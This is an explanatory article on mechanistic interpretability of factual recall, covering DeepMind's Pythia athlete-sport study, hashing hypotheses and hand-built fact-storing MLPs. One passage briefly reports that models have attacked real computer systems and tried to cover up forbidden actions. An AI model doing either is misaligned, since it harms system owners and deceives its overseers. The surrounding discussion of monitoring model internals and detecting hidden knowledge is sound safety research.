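DeepMind used Pythia 2.8B, a model with 32 layers, numbered from 0. It was the smallest model that could do the task competently for many athletes. Each prompt began with a completed example about the golfer Tiger Woods and continued with a line such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The example showed that the answer should be a sport, and golf did not favour any of the three possible answers: baseball, basketball and American football.

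Google DeepMind took athletes from the public database Wikidata and kept 1,500 for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. These probably include some lucky guesses, since random picks would be right for about a third of the athletes whose sport the model hadn't learned, and the threshold removes only low-confidence guesses.

To find where the model reads the sport from, the team replaced one component's output at a time with its output for an athlete in another sport, and measured only the direct effect on the final prediction. A few attention heads accounted for most of this effect. They mostly attend from the end of the prompt to the last token of the name, so the sport must already be present there. The most important head, head 20 in layer 16, also supplies much of what the next five pass on. From this head's weights, the team built a fixed readout that converts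 the vector at the last name token into a score for each sport. The readout needs no training, so it is harder to overfit than a probe.

The team then removed parts of the prompt and the model, one after another, and checked how often the readout still gave the right sport. They gave the model only the athlete's name, replaced the outputs of the attention layers from layer 2 onwards with their averages, and later replaced the output of MLP layer 1 with its average too.

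| What remains of the model | Correct sport |
|---|---|
| Whole model | 100% (by selection) |
| Layers 0–15 and the readout | 98% |
| Layers 0–6 and the readout | about 90% |
| The same, given only the name, with no attention after layer 1 | 85% |
| The same, without MLP layer 1 | 81% |
| Two-token names only, with the vectors for the two parts simply added | 86% |

The last figure is higher because it covers only two-token names, such as Michael Jordan. For these, the team could also fix how strongly each head attends to each token. The first two layers then only add a vector for the first name to a vector for the surname. The sum passes through MLP layers 2 to 6, which have about 10,000 neurons each, and the readout gives the answer. The team calls this the effective model.

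This worked well as ordinary circuit analysis. It reduced a model with 2.8 billion parameters to a sum, five MLP layers and a readout, which together still identify the correct sport 86% of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. It also showed that the model looks up an athlete's sport whenever it reads the name, even if nobody has asked about sport. Everything that remained unexplained was inside the five MLP layers.

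### One neuron for several athletes

Those layers have to respond to the combination of first name and surname, which a single neuron can detect. Let "is Michael" and "is Jordan" equal 1 when that part of the name is present and 0 otherwise. Then

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{is Michael} + \text{is Jordan} - 1)$$

equals 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith, Keith Jordan or Keith Smith, because ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. This is the logical operation AND.

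A model with one such neuron per athlete would be easy to read but would not use superposition. Google DeepMind therefore tested a version in which athletes share neurons, called single-step detokenization. Each neuron fires for several athletes, and each athlete activates several neurons. A neuron shared by Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would compute

$$(\text{Michael or Tim}) \text{ and } (\text{Jordan or Duncan}).$$

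A neuron that fires for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also fire for Tim Jordan, and it would add facts about both real players whenever it fired. Other neurons can compensate for this. If a second neuron fires for Michael Jordan and LeBron James, then Michael Jordan activates both neurons, but Tim Jordan activates only the first. With enough neurons, each covering a different set of athletes, the correct facts add up and the errors tend to cancel.

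If this account were true, a researcher could write down the mechanism despite the superposition. The account also has two consequences that the team could test. First, each neuron would directly take the parts of the name as input and output facts, so the five layers would work in parallel, and one large layer could in principle replace them. Second, because the neurons would respond to the person rather than the question, the same neurons would matter for every fact about an athlete.

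### Evidence against a single step

The team tested whether the MLP layers work in parallel, without using each other's output. For each pair of layers, they replaced the earlier layer's contribution to the later layer's input with an average over athletes, and left the earlier layer's effect on the attention heads intact. Performance fell significantly, especially when the earlier layer was layer 2, which suggests that the layers don't work purely in parallel. The loss changed more than the accuracy did, which is common when many components contribute to an answer and removing one seldom changes which answer ranks first.

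The team considers this weak evidence. Layer 2 might, for example, always double the surname's vector, and later layers might rely on the doubled version. Cutting the connection would then do damage even if layer 2 performed no lookup.

Google DeepMind tested whether the same neurons contribute to every fact about an athlete. It chose Michael Jordan because the model knew a lot about him, and found nine suitable facts, including his sport, his team, the state where he went to college, his shirt number and his role in the film *Space Jam*. It set each neuron in the five layers to its average value, one neuron at a time, and recorded how the log probability of each of the nine answers changed. If the facts shared neurons, a neuron that mattered for one should have mattered for the others. But the correlations between the effects on different facts were very low, except for a moderate one between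 the year the NBA drafted Jordan and the year he played at the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years.

This result comes from a single athlete, and other neurons may compensate when one is disabled, which would make the measurements less reliable. The result also does not rule out a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which several groups of neurons each detect Jordan and output a few of the facts.

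The remaining test asked where the model computes the AND. For this, the team defined a quantity it calls the non-linear excess. For a neuron and the name Michael Jordan, it is

$$E = n(\text{Michael Jordan}) - n(\text{other Jordan}) - n(\text{Michael other}) + n(\text{other other}),$$

where $n$ is the neuron's average activation on names of each kind. Suppose a neuron starts at 1 and adds 2 for "Michael" and 3 for "Jordan". Its excess is 6 − 4 − 3 + 1 = 0, because it treats the two parts separately. A neuron that computes AND has an excess of 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, and one that computes OR has 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. To get the averages, the team combined about 100 first names with about 100 surnames, so "other other" covers some 10,000 names, while the first term comes from Michael Jordan alone.

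A neuron can have a positive excess without computing the AND itself, because it may just pass on a result from an earlier layer. The team therefore measured the excess before and after each neuron's nonlinear function (GELU, a smoothed ReLU) and counted only the increase. They weighted each increase by the neuron's direct effect on the readout, added up the results, and divided the sum by the total excess in the readout. If single-step detokenization were correct, this ratio should be close to 100%, but the median was about 23%.

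So most of the combined-name signal depends on ANDs that earlier neurons had already computed, which means there must be intermediate steps. The team regards this as strong evidence but is wary of the measure, which takes differences of differences of differences and involved many subjective choices. For example, it counts a negative excess before the GELU as zero, although the model might use the negative part of the function to build an AND. Attempts to allow for this still left the ratio far from 1. Single-step detokenization failed all three tests, which have different weaknesses, so the team was right to reject it, at least in its simple form.

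### Scrambling the name before looking it up

The team next hypothesized that the model uses any intermediate steps to remove misleading similarities between names before looking up the sport. Michael Jordan and Michael Smith, for example, have similar summed vectors because they share a first name, but sharing a first name doesn't make them more likely to play the same sport.

Suppose each part of a name has a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all the others. A neuron for basketball players could use the sum of the vectors for Michael, Jordan, Tim and Duncan as its incoming weights. It would score 2 for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, but also 2 for Tim Jordan and Michael Duncan, so no cut-off could separate the real players from the swapped names. Suppose instead that earlier layers give each full name its own vector of length 1, almost perpendicular to the others even when the names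 share a part. The neuron can then use the sum of the vectors for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, which gives the real players a score of about 1 and the swapped names about 0.

In the team's "hash and lookup" hypothesis, hashing layers produce a code for each athlete, and lookup layers, which hold all the knowledge, map the codes to facts. Even an MLP with random weights should be fairly good at hashing, since it only has to obscure existing similarities. The hypothesis would also explain the low correlations for Michael Jordan, because one neuron could respond to the codes of all basketball players and another to those of everyone on a Chicago team.

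The strong form of the hypothesis predicts that hashing treats known and unknown names alike, and that nobody can decode the sport better than chance until the lookup begins. The team did not expect all of this to be true. Even if a network started out with pure hashing, further training would probably adjust the early layers to favour known names, since weights that ignore the data would otherwise be wasted.

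### How hash-like the layers are

The strong form of the hashing hypothesis failed. The team trained probes on 80% of the names to predict the sport from the residual stream after each layer, tested them on the rest, and repeated this with ten random splits. Probes on the summed name vectors alone were about 50% accurate, because some names indicate the sport. Accuracy then rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. Layers 2 to 4, which should have been hashing, were already adding information about the sport. Accuracy rose more between layers 4 and 5, so some specialisation is possible, but the model has no clean boundary between hashing and lookup.

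The team also created unknown names by recombining the athletes' first names and surnames, and found that known names produced larger MLP outputs than unknown ones as early as layer 1. This is weaker evidence against hashing, because a model could hash every name and still handle common ones more efficiently.

Other results fit the hypothesis better. If a layer $f$ treated the parts of a name separately, swapping the surnames of two athletes would not change the sum of its outputs:

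$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan}).$$

The team measured the distance between the two sides, then divided it by the distance they got after replacing the swapped names with two random unknown names. A ratio of 0 means the layer fully preserves the additive structure. A ratio near 1 means Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan are no closer to the two real players than the random names are.

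The ratio was between 0.6 and 0.7 for most of the MLP layers' outputs and slightly lower in layer 2. In the residual stream, which still carries the original sum, it rose from about 0.3 after layer 2 to 0.5 after layer 6. Any nonlinear layer breaks additive structure to some extent, so the team repeated the measurement with randomly shuffled weights and got only 0.2 to 0.4. Training has apparently made these layers scramble names more than shuffled weights do. Starting from unknown names made no significant difference, as one would expect if the model scrambles every name it reads.

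"Hash-like" therefore fairly describes one thing the layers do. The team's best guess is a partial version of the hypothesis, in which early layers break up the structure of the name and add some information about the sport, and later layers strengthen that information considerably. The evidence is consistent with this, but Google DeepMind points out that the partial version is extremely hard to falsify. Almost any mixture of scrambling and gradual recognition would fit it. It also doesn't explain how the later layers get from a particular code to the right sport, so it is not yet a mechanism.

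### The baseball neuron

The team did find one neuron with a recognisable role. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 is more active for a randomly chosen baseball player than for a randomly chosen athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. The model also uses this neuron. The loss on baseball players was originally 0.167, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of about 85% for the right answer. When the team set the neuron to its average value, the loss rose to 0.284 (about 75%), and when they set it to zero, the loss rose to 0.559 (about 57%).

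The neuron's incoming weights partly match the direction it writes to, so it strengthens a baseball signal that is already there. But it does more than boost the final signal. When the team removed the direction it writes to from its input, along with the two directions that the readout uses for baseball, the neuron still ranked athletes correctly 83% of the time, down from about 89%.

The team hoped to show that this extra work was lookup. If the neuron detects individual codes, it should respond to something in each baseball player's vector that no other athlete shares. To test this, the team removed from each athlete's vector everything that could be expressed as a combination of the other 1,500 or so athletes' vectors, which took away about 60% of the 2,560 dimensions. The neuron could still pick out baseball players from what was left, with a success rate of about 60%, compared with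 50% by chance.

One member of the team was excited about this result but later realised that it did not distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose every baseball player's vector is the same baseball direction plus a lot of random noise, with no individual code for the neuron to look up. Because the examples are noisy, an estimate of the shared direction from 1,500 of them is inexact. Removing that estimate leaves some of the shared direction behind, and the neuron can respond to it.

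The neuron also responds to things other than baseball. In news text, it was active in baseball-like contexts and for some other sports, such as cricket. In Wikipedia articles, it responded to "External" in the heading "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that the response to "goal" makes sense because the neuron also lowers the score for American football, which has no goalkeepers.

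The neuron signals the answer itself, so it is consistent with the claim that pure memorisation has no meaningful intermediate steps. It does not show how the weights identify George Brett as a baseball player.

### How far the negative result reaches

The team's failure is weaker evidence about fact lookup in general than it may appear. They studied 1,500 facts in five layers with about 50,000 neurons, which they acknowledge left the problem under-determined. They expect Pythia to know more than 50,000 facts in total.

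With 2,560 incoming and 2,560 outgoing weights per neuron, the layers have about 256 million weights. At two bits per parameter, the rate Allen-Zhu and Li measured for invented biographies, they could hold roughly 500 million bits. Recording which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays takes less than 2,400 bits. Even if Pythia stores facts far less efficiently, nearly all the content of these neurons concerns something other than athletes' sports. A neuron that looks random across athletes might follow a clear pattern across everything it responds to, and a study of athletes alone would miss that pattern.

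The study also covered only one model and one kind of fact, and the detailed tests used two-token names. The 50% accuracy on the summed name vectors shows that the pairing of real names with sports is not purely arbitrary. The team tested only a few specific hypotheses, which Nanda says reflected a personal gut feeling about what might be going on.

The team trained small networks, with one or two MLP layers, to assign random binary labels to pairs of integers. This should have removed several of these problems, because the team knew every fact the networks had to store, could generate as many facts as it liked, and could rule out any help from rules of thumb. But it found these networks no easier to interpret. It saw no sign that only a few components mattered, and it found no meaningful intermediate states.

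The study's best evidence would have been experiments that the team didn't publish. Lawrence Chan, who had worked with Nanda on the modular addition network, noticed that the posts by Nanda and colleagues mention the experiments but don't describe them. The team told Chan that it had run several and left them out because the results were all negative. Outsiders therefore can't tell how large the networks were or which methods the team tried on them.

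The team came to suspect that the lookup may be fundamentally uninterpretable, but wrote that it was "nowhere near" being able to rule out an explanation, and that many promising techniques remained untried. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on the posts, later proposed retraining the five layers to change one athlete's sport, while penalising all other changes, to see which weights move. Repeating this for many athletes might reveal how widely the model spreads each fact. Nanda doubted that it would work, because training can leave the old fact in place and add a stronger one elsewhere that overrides it. The weights that move would then show where a new fact can be stored rather than where the old one was.

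### Multi-token embeddings

Nanda and colleagues instead recommend treating the early MLP layers as a single unit, like a model's table of token embeddings, which nobody expects to have an internal mechanism. These layers take a name of several tokens and produce a vector for the person, which the team calls a multi-token embedding. Different directions in this vector represent the person's sport, team and other attributes. A researcher can study what the vector represents and how later layers use it without explaining how the early layers compute it.

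The analogy is imperfect because there are far too many possible strings of tokens to list, unlike the rows of a token table. The team answers that only the names of known people and things matter here, and these are a much smaller set. It also expects most of the computation that matters for safety to happen in the middle and late layers, which take these facts as inputs.

The recommendation assumes that a name gets much the same vector whatever the surrounding text. This was roughly true for athletes, where removing the rest of the prompt did little harm. The team also tested whether early layers in general process only nearby tokens. It ran Pythia on ordinary text, then on excerpts containing only a token and up to nine tokens before it, and compared the resulting vectors. In the early layers, their cosine similarity was above 0.9 even at layer 0 (identical directions would give 1), but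 often below 0.95. The match was particularly poor for punctuation and for words such as "and" or "of". Early layers therefore process mostly nearby tokens, but more distant text has some influence from the start.

The team did not use sparse autoencoders, which became popular as the project was ending, but they would probably not have changed the outcome. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each of a model's internal vectors as a combination of a few features, which researchers hope people can interpret. The team guessed that sparse autoencoders would find features for first names, surnames and sports, and perhaps one for each famous person if the autoencoders were large enough. But such features describe the vectors before and after a layer. To explain how the layer turns one into the other, a researcher would still have to account for all the neurons in between.

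Treating the lookup as a sealed unit has a drawback that the team mentions only in a footnote. Without understanding how the layers work, researchers can't easily verify that they have found all the facts the layers supply. As a partial remedy, the team suggests measuring how much of the model's predictive ability on typical text the known facts account for. If they account for nearly all of it, any missing facts contribute little on average. But a fact about a rarely mentioned name would barely affect that average, so the check is least useful for rare or deliberately hidden facts.

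### Reactions and later work

Chan was more pessimistic than the team about fully reverse-engineering a language model. Even very large models do some pure memorisation. For instance, many can recite canary strings, random sequences that developers plant in documents to find out whether a model has trained on them. Chan wrote that a large enough sparse autoencoder might find a feature for Michael Jordan, but that it is unclear what it could find for a string with no internal structure. In the worst case, a model that hashes its inputs and looks them up would contain no interpretable features beyond trivial ones.

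Chan hoped that no interesting reasoning depends much on uninterpretable memorisation. Researchers might then recognise the circuits that use the facts behind a dangerous capability, even if they never learn how the model stores those facts or what all of them are. This is close to the team's own recommendation and has the same weakness, because a researcher who does not know all the facts may misjudge what a circuit will do with them.

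About a year after publication, Nanda reviewed the project and called its results fairly negative. Nanda thought it had been worth trying given what was known at the time, but saw the outcome as a reason to pursue other approaches, such as transcoders, which are more interpretable replacements for MLP layers. Nanda still considered it one of the more trustworthy studies of factual recall, but noted that it had taken too long and that few researchers had built on it.

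The two groups best known for trying to reverse-engineer language models have since changed their priorities. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the DeepMind team no longer aims to understand a model completely and prefers problems where it can measure progress on today's systems. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to decompose networks into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour, but it now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

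These decisions are only indirect evidence about fact lookup, because a team could change course for other reasons even if it believed that every fact had a readable mechanism. Lindsey says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but also gives reasons unrelated to memorised facts. Recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need ways to monitor what happens inside them. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know why.

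Some researchers have become more optimistic about interpreting individual neurons. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argued that the field had misread its classic evidence for superposition. From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons have one main function, counting the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi considers this work important but warns against comparing the 90% directly with an earlier estimate of 1.7%, and does not expect interpretability to be solved soon.

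If Cammarata is right, DeepMind may have been too quick to assume that neurons in these layers mix unrelated things. But even if a neuron has one clear role, researchers may be unable to explain briefly why a particular name activates it. The baseball neuron's main role was easy to recognise, for example, but the lookup remained unexplained.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, cite a companion study which concluded that models implement facts "in a distributed and interpretable manner". This conflicts with DeepMind's guess that the early layers have little more interpretable structure to find, although a set of neurons can be interpretable without providing a description shorter than the table. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the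 methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. Studying individual neurons helped them see how, so researchers may be able to check for some hidden facts without fully explaining the lookup.

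## Writing facts into weights without training

DeepMind tried to work out how a trained model's weights look up a fact. Other researchers try to write the weights themselves, starting from a table of facts. This is a good test of understanding, because anyone who knows how a layer stores facts should be able to fill one without training it, and that layer should hold about as many facts as a trained layer of the same size. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with the "forensic approach" of most earlier work, in which researchers probe a trained model's neurons to find where it stores facts.

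### Adding up facts in one matrix

The simplest recipe dates from the 1970s and needs only one matrix. Each key and each value is a vector. Multiplying a value, written as a column, by its key, written as a row, gives a matrix, and the memory is the sum of these matrices over all the facts:

$$W = \sum_j v_{f(j)}\,k_j^{\top},$$

where $f(j)$ is the number of the value that belongs to key $j$. Researchers call this a linear associative memory, or a Hebbian memory, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed that connections between brain cells strengthen when the cells are active together. A lookup takes one multiplication:

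$$W k_i = \underbrace{v_{f(i)}\,(k_i \cdot k_i)}_{\text{signal}} + \underbrace{\sum_{j \neq i} v_{f(j)}\,(k_j \cdot k_i)}_{\text{crosstalk}}.$$

If every key has length 1, the signal is exactly the right value, and the output is that value plus noise, which is the crosstalk from all the other facts. The crosstalk would vanish if the keys were all perpendicular to each other, but this is impossible with more than $d$ keys, where $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The model scores every candidate value by its dot product with the output and picks the highest, much as a language model picks its next token.

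Suppose the vectors have $d = 1{,}000$ entries and point in random directions, and each key has a different value. The dot product of two such vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.032$ in size and equally likely to be positive or negative. Each unrelated fact changes a candidate's score by the product of two such dot products, one between keys and one between values, which is about 0.001 in size. Because the signs are random, the contributions of $F$ facts add up to about $\sqrt{F}/d$.

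| Stored facts | Average score of the right value | Typical crosstalk | Typical score of the best wrong value | Facts recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.4 | practically all |
| 100,000 | 1 | 0.32 | 1.4 | about a tenth |

With crosstalk of 0.32 against a signal of 1, the right value outscores any given wrong value about 99% of the time. But it has to outscore all 99,999 of them, and at least one usually scores higher.

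This memory is easy to understand but inefficient. With 10,000 possible values, each fact carries 13.3 bits, so 10,000 facts carry about 133,000 bits. The matrix has a million weights, so it stores about 0.13 bits per weight, compared with the 2 bits that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in trained models.

Every weight contains a small contribution from every fact, but a one-line procedure can look up any fact, as with XOR retrieval. We can also change the value of key $i$ simply by adding $(v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})\,k_i^{\top}$ to the matrix. This changes nearly all the weights by amounts we can compute in advance, and affects other facts only through a slight change in crosstalk.

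A single matrix has two other weaknesses. Its capacity depends on the length of the vectors, so a designer cannot increase that capacity without widening the residual stream. It is also linear, so if a name's vector is the sum of its parts, the matrix cannot distinguish real players' names from names made by swapping parts between players. An MLP layer can avoid both problems because its neurons are nonlinear and the designer can add as many as needed.

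### Solving for the weights

Garcia and colleagues credit Eshaan Nichani, Jason Lee and Alberto Bietti with the first explicit recipe for a fact-storing MLP, published in 2024. The recipe is proven to work with a number of parameters proportional to $K\log^{12}V$ for $K$ keys and $V$ values, whereas the counting bound requires only $K \log V$. For 10,000 values, the extra factor of $\log^{11}V$ is about 40 billion. In practice the recipe needs far fewer parameters than the proof guarantees, but it assumes that keys and values point in random directions, which isn't true of the vectors in language models.

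Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, removed the extra factor for values that are not too tightly clustered. They used a gated MLP, the kind found in many recent language models, which has two input matrices instead of one:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = B\big(\sigma(Gx) \odot (Ax)\big).$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, so $G$ determines each neuron's gate value and $A$ determines the number that the gate value multiplies.

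A special case shows how this can store a table. Suppose the vector for a name has a 1 at the position of the first name, a −1 at the position of the surname and zeros elsewhere. With a simple choice of $G$, the gate opens only for the first name's neuron, because ReLU turns the −1 into zero. That neuron's row of $A$ has one weight for each surname, and the −1 in the input selects the weight for that surname and flips its sign. If the weight in the row for "Michael" and the column for "Jordan" is −7, the output is 7, which could be the code for basketball. Each fact occupies one weight, so a researcher could read the whole table off the matrix.

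Realistic keys do not have this form, so Dugan and colleagues fill $G$ with random numbers and solve for the entries of $A$. Each fact gives one linear equation, and for almost any set of keys the equations have a solution if $A$ has at least as many entries as there are facts. With vectors of 1,000 entries, ten neurons are enough to return any chosen number for each of 10,000 keys. Each entry of $A$ usually depends on all the facts, so individual facts can no longer be read from the matrix.

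To return a vector instead of a number, the recipe uses a random matrix to compress each value's target vector into a short code. It repeats the single-number procedure for each entry of the code, then uses the same matrix to expand the code at the output. The code's length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of values, which keeps the number of parameters low.

In experiments, the recipe needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the 2024 recipe, but still about 20 times as many as an MLP trained by gradient descent. When Dugan and colleagues kept the two-stage form but trained both stages, the network needed only about 4 times as many as the MLP. So roughly a factor of 4 comes from the form of the network, and the remaining factor of 5 from how the recipe sets the weights.

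The project also produced a useful prediction about trained networks. The recipe depends on a quantity called decodability, which measures how well an output can separate each value from its closest competitor:

$$\rho(V) = \max_{u}\,\min_{i \neq j} \frac{(v_i - v_j)\cdot u_i}{\|u_i\|\,\|v_i - v_j\|},$$

where $u_i$ is the output that the network should give for value $i$. For a fixed number of facts, decodability predicted the required size of both constructed and trained MLPs with an $R^2$ above 0.97. A standard measure of how much vectors overlap managed only about 0.10 for the trained ones. However, decodability depends only on the value vectors. It measures how hard the values are to tell apart, which would matter however a network stored them, so the result does not show that trained networks use the same method.

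### Comparing the query with every key

Garcia and colleagues (2026) found a simpler recipe. They fill both $A$ and $G$ with random numbers and drop the function $\sigma$, so each neuron multiplies two random weighted sums of the input. With $\phi(x) = (Ax)\odot(Gx)$ for the resulting activations, the output matrix is a Hebbian memory that uses activations as keys:

$$B = \sum_j v_{f(j)}\,\phi(k_j)^{\top}.$$

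There are no equations to solve. For a query $q$, the layer returns

$$\mathrm{MLP}(q) = \sum_j v_{f(j)}\,K(k_j, q), \qquad K(k_j,q) = \phi(k_j)\cdot\phi(q) \approx (k_j\cdot q)^2.$$

This sums all the stored values, each weighted by the squared dot product of its key and the query. The single matrix used the ordinary dot product as the weight. Squaring helps because it leaves a perfect match at 1 but shrinks a chance overlap of 0.032 to 0.001.

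A layer with $m$ neurons only approximates the square, with a typical error of about $1/\sqrt{m}$. The crosstalk is therefore about $\sqrt{F/(md)}$. With vectors of 1,000 entries and 10,000 neurons, 100,000 facts produce crosstalk of about 0.1, so the layer recalls nearly all of them, whereas the single matrix lost nine tenths.

Garcia and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about the decoding margin, which is the score of the right value minus the score of a wrong one. For random keys and values, the smallest margin in the whole table satisfies

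$$\gamma_{\min} \ge 1 - C\sqrt{\frac{F\log F}{md}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The layer recalls every fact if the margin is positive, so the number of parameters, which is proportional to $md$, has to grow in proportion to $F \log F$. The counting bound grows at the same rate when there are as many values as keys. The match is slightly less good than it looks, because the guarantee treats weights as exact real numbers. With limited precision, the total number of bits exceeds the minimum by a further logarithmic factor.

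Two of the three matrices, $A$ and $G$, are random and contain no facts. A short program can regenerate them from a seed, then compute $B$ from the keys, the values and the table. In the example with 10,000 neurons, the program and its inputs describe all 30 million weights, but someone who saw only the weights would find 20 million random numbers and 10 million sums of 100,000 terms each.

Garcia and colleagues got their best results by extending the plain recipe to correct for correlations between neurons and using least squares to fit $A$ and $G$ to the particular keys and values. This version needed 10 to 104 times fewer parameters than the 2024 recipe, but still about 6 to 10 times more than training.

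They also tried more realistic vectors, taken from the input and output of an MLP layer in the middle of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. The number of parameters again grew at the predicted rate for tables of 512 to 16,384 pairs. But they built a new layer to store these pairs and did not examine how Qwen's own layer works.

### Built layers inside a transformer

A stored fact is useful only if the rest of the model can retrieve it. Attention rarely delivers the exact key to the MLP, because it also picks up traces of other tokens. Garcia and colleagues placed a key among meaningless tokens and trained a one-layer transformer to return its value at the end. An MLP has stored all its facts as soon as every margin is positive, but the transformer recalled them reliably only once the margins were well above zero. The noise from attention also grew with the number of meaningless tokens. Dugan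 and colleagues had already found that changes that let an MLP store more facts could also make it more sensitive to noise and harder for a transformer to use.

In these tests, the best constructed layers needed at most 3 times as many parameters as trained ones. To make the transformer rely on the MLP, the researchers removed the residual connection after attention and fixed two of the attention matrices. They then checked that the transformer still worked after they replaced the MLP with one that stored a different table. When they instead measured accuracy on the original table, the transformers could hold 2 to 8 times as many facts, which suggests that attention had learned some of them. In an ordinary transformer, facts may therefore not stay in the layer intended for them.

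Replacing an MLP also offers a way to change facts. Garcia and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 16,384 pairs of books and authors, with one MLP for the facts and a small separate module for the wording of the sentences. To edit some of the facts, they built a new MLP for the entire revised table and swapped it in. They compared this with three methods that adjust the existing weights. These are the results after changing 10% of the authors:

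| Method | Edited facts right | Other facts right | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP swapping | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.999 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2% | 76.6% | 0.550 |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| ROME | 83.4% | 0.1% | 0.003 |

The overall score also reflects whether edits carry over to new phrasings. Swapping raised perplexity on the other words in the sentences by only about 2%.

The comparison isn't quite fair. The team trained the new MLP in this test with gradient descent, and used the closed-form recipe only in a separate test. In that test, with twice as many neurons, swapping scored above 0.98 and the best alternative scored 0.847. More importantly, swapping requires a complete list of the facts and their keys, because it rebuilds the whole table even to change only some of the facts. Nobody has such a list for the MLP layers of a real language model, and those layers do more than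 store facts.

### Why any MLP can be read as a memory

Garcia and colleagues also prove that every MLP is a Hebbian memory, including those trained in the ordinary way. The proof is too general to explain how language models store facts.

Take any MLP of the form $B\phi(x)$, choose a set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_F$, and record the MLP's own outputs, $y_i = B\phi(x_i)$. Let $\Sigma = \frac{1}{F}\sum_i \phi(x_i)\phi(x_i)^{\top}$, which describes how the neurons' activations vary together. A Hebbian memory of these examples, corrected for those correlations, gives

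$$\frac{1}{F}\sum_i y_i\,\phi(x_i)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z) = B\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}\phi(z) = B\phi(z)$$

for every input $z$. The first step replaces $y_i$ with $B\phi(x_i)$, and then $\Sigma$ cancels.

The identity requires only that $\Sigma$ has an inverse, so there must be at least as many examples as neurons. The examples don't need to be facts that the network learned, and the outputs don't need to be correct. The identity holds for an MLP with random weights, and also for one that adds modulo 113 by rotating around a circle, as long as none of its neurons are redundant. If we choose exactly as many examples as there are neurons, the corrected similarity between any two different examples is zero. The network then looks like a perfect lookup table for whichever examples we picked.

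The identity, like a list of each neuron's activations, therefore cannot show whether a network memorises or generalises. It still helps in designing layers, because it turns the problem of storing facts into one of choosing a good measure of similarity.

### Random pairs and silent neurons

These recipes assume that each key already has its own vector. But names often span several tokens, so other experiments use tables with pairs of tokens as keys and random values.

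*Progress report on a Toy Model Of Memorization* (2025) describes networks trained on a square table of random bits, with one token choosing the row and the other the column. Each neuron receives a number from each token, adds the two and applies ReLU, so its outputs for all token pairs form a table. In the following example, the tables of two neurons, P and Q, add up to the target. P responds when each token is 1 or 3, and Q responds when the first token is 1 or 2 and the second is 2.

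| | Second token 1 | Second token 2 | Second token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First token 1** | 1 (from P) | 1 (from Q) | 1 (from P) |
| **First token 2** | 0 | 1 (from Q) | 0 |
| **First token 3** | 1 (from P) | 0 | 1 (from P) |

P has the form DeepMind tested for athletes, "(Michael or Tim) and (Jordan or Duncan)". In the trained networks, the neurons' tables contained arbitrary numbers rather than zeros and ones, and the solution was spread over all the neurons. Training stored about 2 bits per parameter. The best hand-made solution stored 1.58 bits per parameter, and the author could not explain the difference.

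In 2026, two researchers made this kind of problem a public challenge. Contestants must write the weights of a small network that maps random pairs of tokens to random labels, and match the number of facts that a trained network can hold. They may use formulas, step-by-step procedures and ridge regression, but not gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser, because the method is supposed to explain how the facts are stored. The organisers first tested which parts of a one-layer transformer mattered. Adding an MLP let it learn 60 to 373% more facts, while replacing attention with a simple sum of two token vectors did no harm and usually helped. The challenge network therefore has only two sets of token weights, a layer of ReLU neurons and a readout, and it must have fewer neurons than there are tokens.

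The organisers' own solution stores facts as patterns of silent neurons. It assigns each label a set of neurons, with overlaps between the sets, and chooses the token weights so that all of a label's neurons are silent whenever that label is correct. Each active neuron lowers the score of every label it is assigned to. Suppose basketball has neurons 1 and 2, and baseball has neurons 2 and 3. For a basketball player, neurons 1 and 2 are silent, so basketball scores zero. If neuron 3 is active, baseball gets a negative score and basketball wins, but if neuron 3 is also silent, the labels tie.

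Silence is a convenient signal because a silent neuron's output is exactly zero, while active neurons can differ in strength. To set the weights for one neuron, the procedure lists all the facts whose labels use it. The most frequent tokens in this list get a weight of −1. If neither token of a listed fact has a −1, both get 0. All remaining tokens get +1. The two weights for a listed fact then never add up to more than zero, so the neuron stays silent, while many other pairs activate it.

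At 90% accuracy, the fully hand-written networks stored about 9.7 times fewer facts than trained networks, though the number of facts grew almost as fast with network size. When the organisers kept the hand-written token weights and trained only the readout, the gap fell to about 3.5 times. At 100% accuracy, the gap for the fully hand-written networks reached about 27 times, and it widened as the networks grew. A method that leaves a few accidental ties can still get most facts right, but avoiding every tie becomes harder as the table grows.

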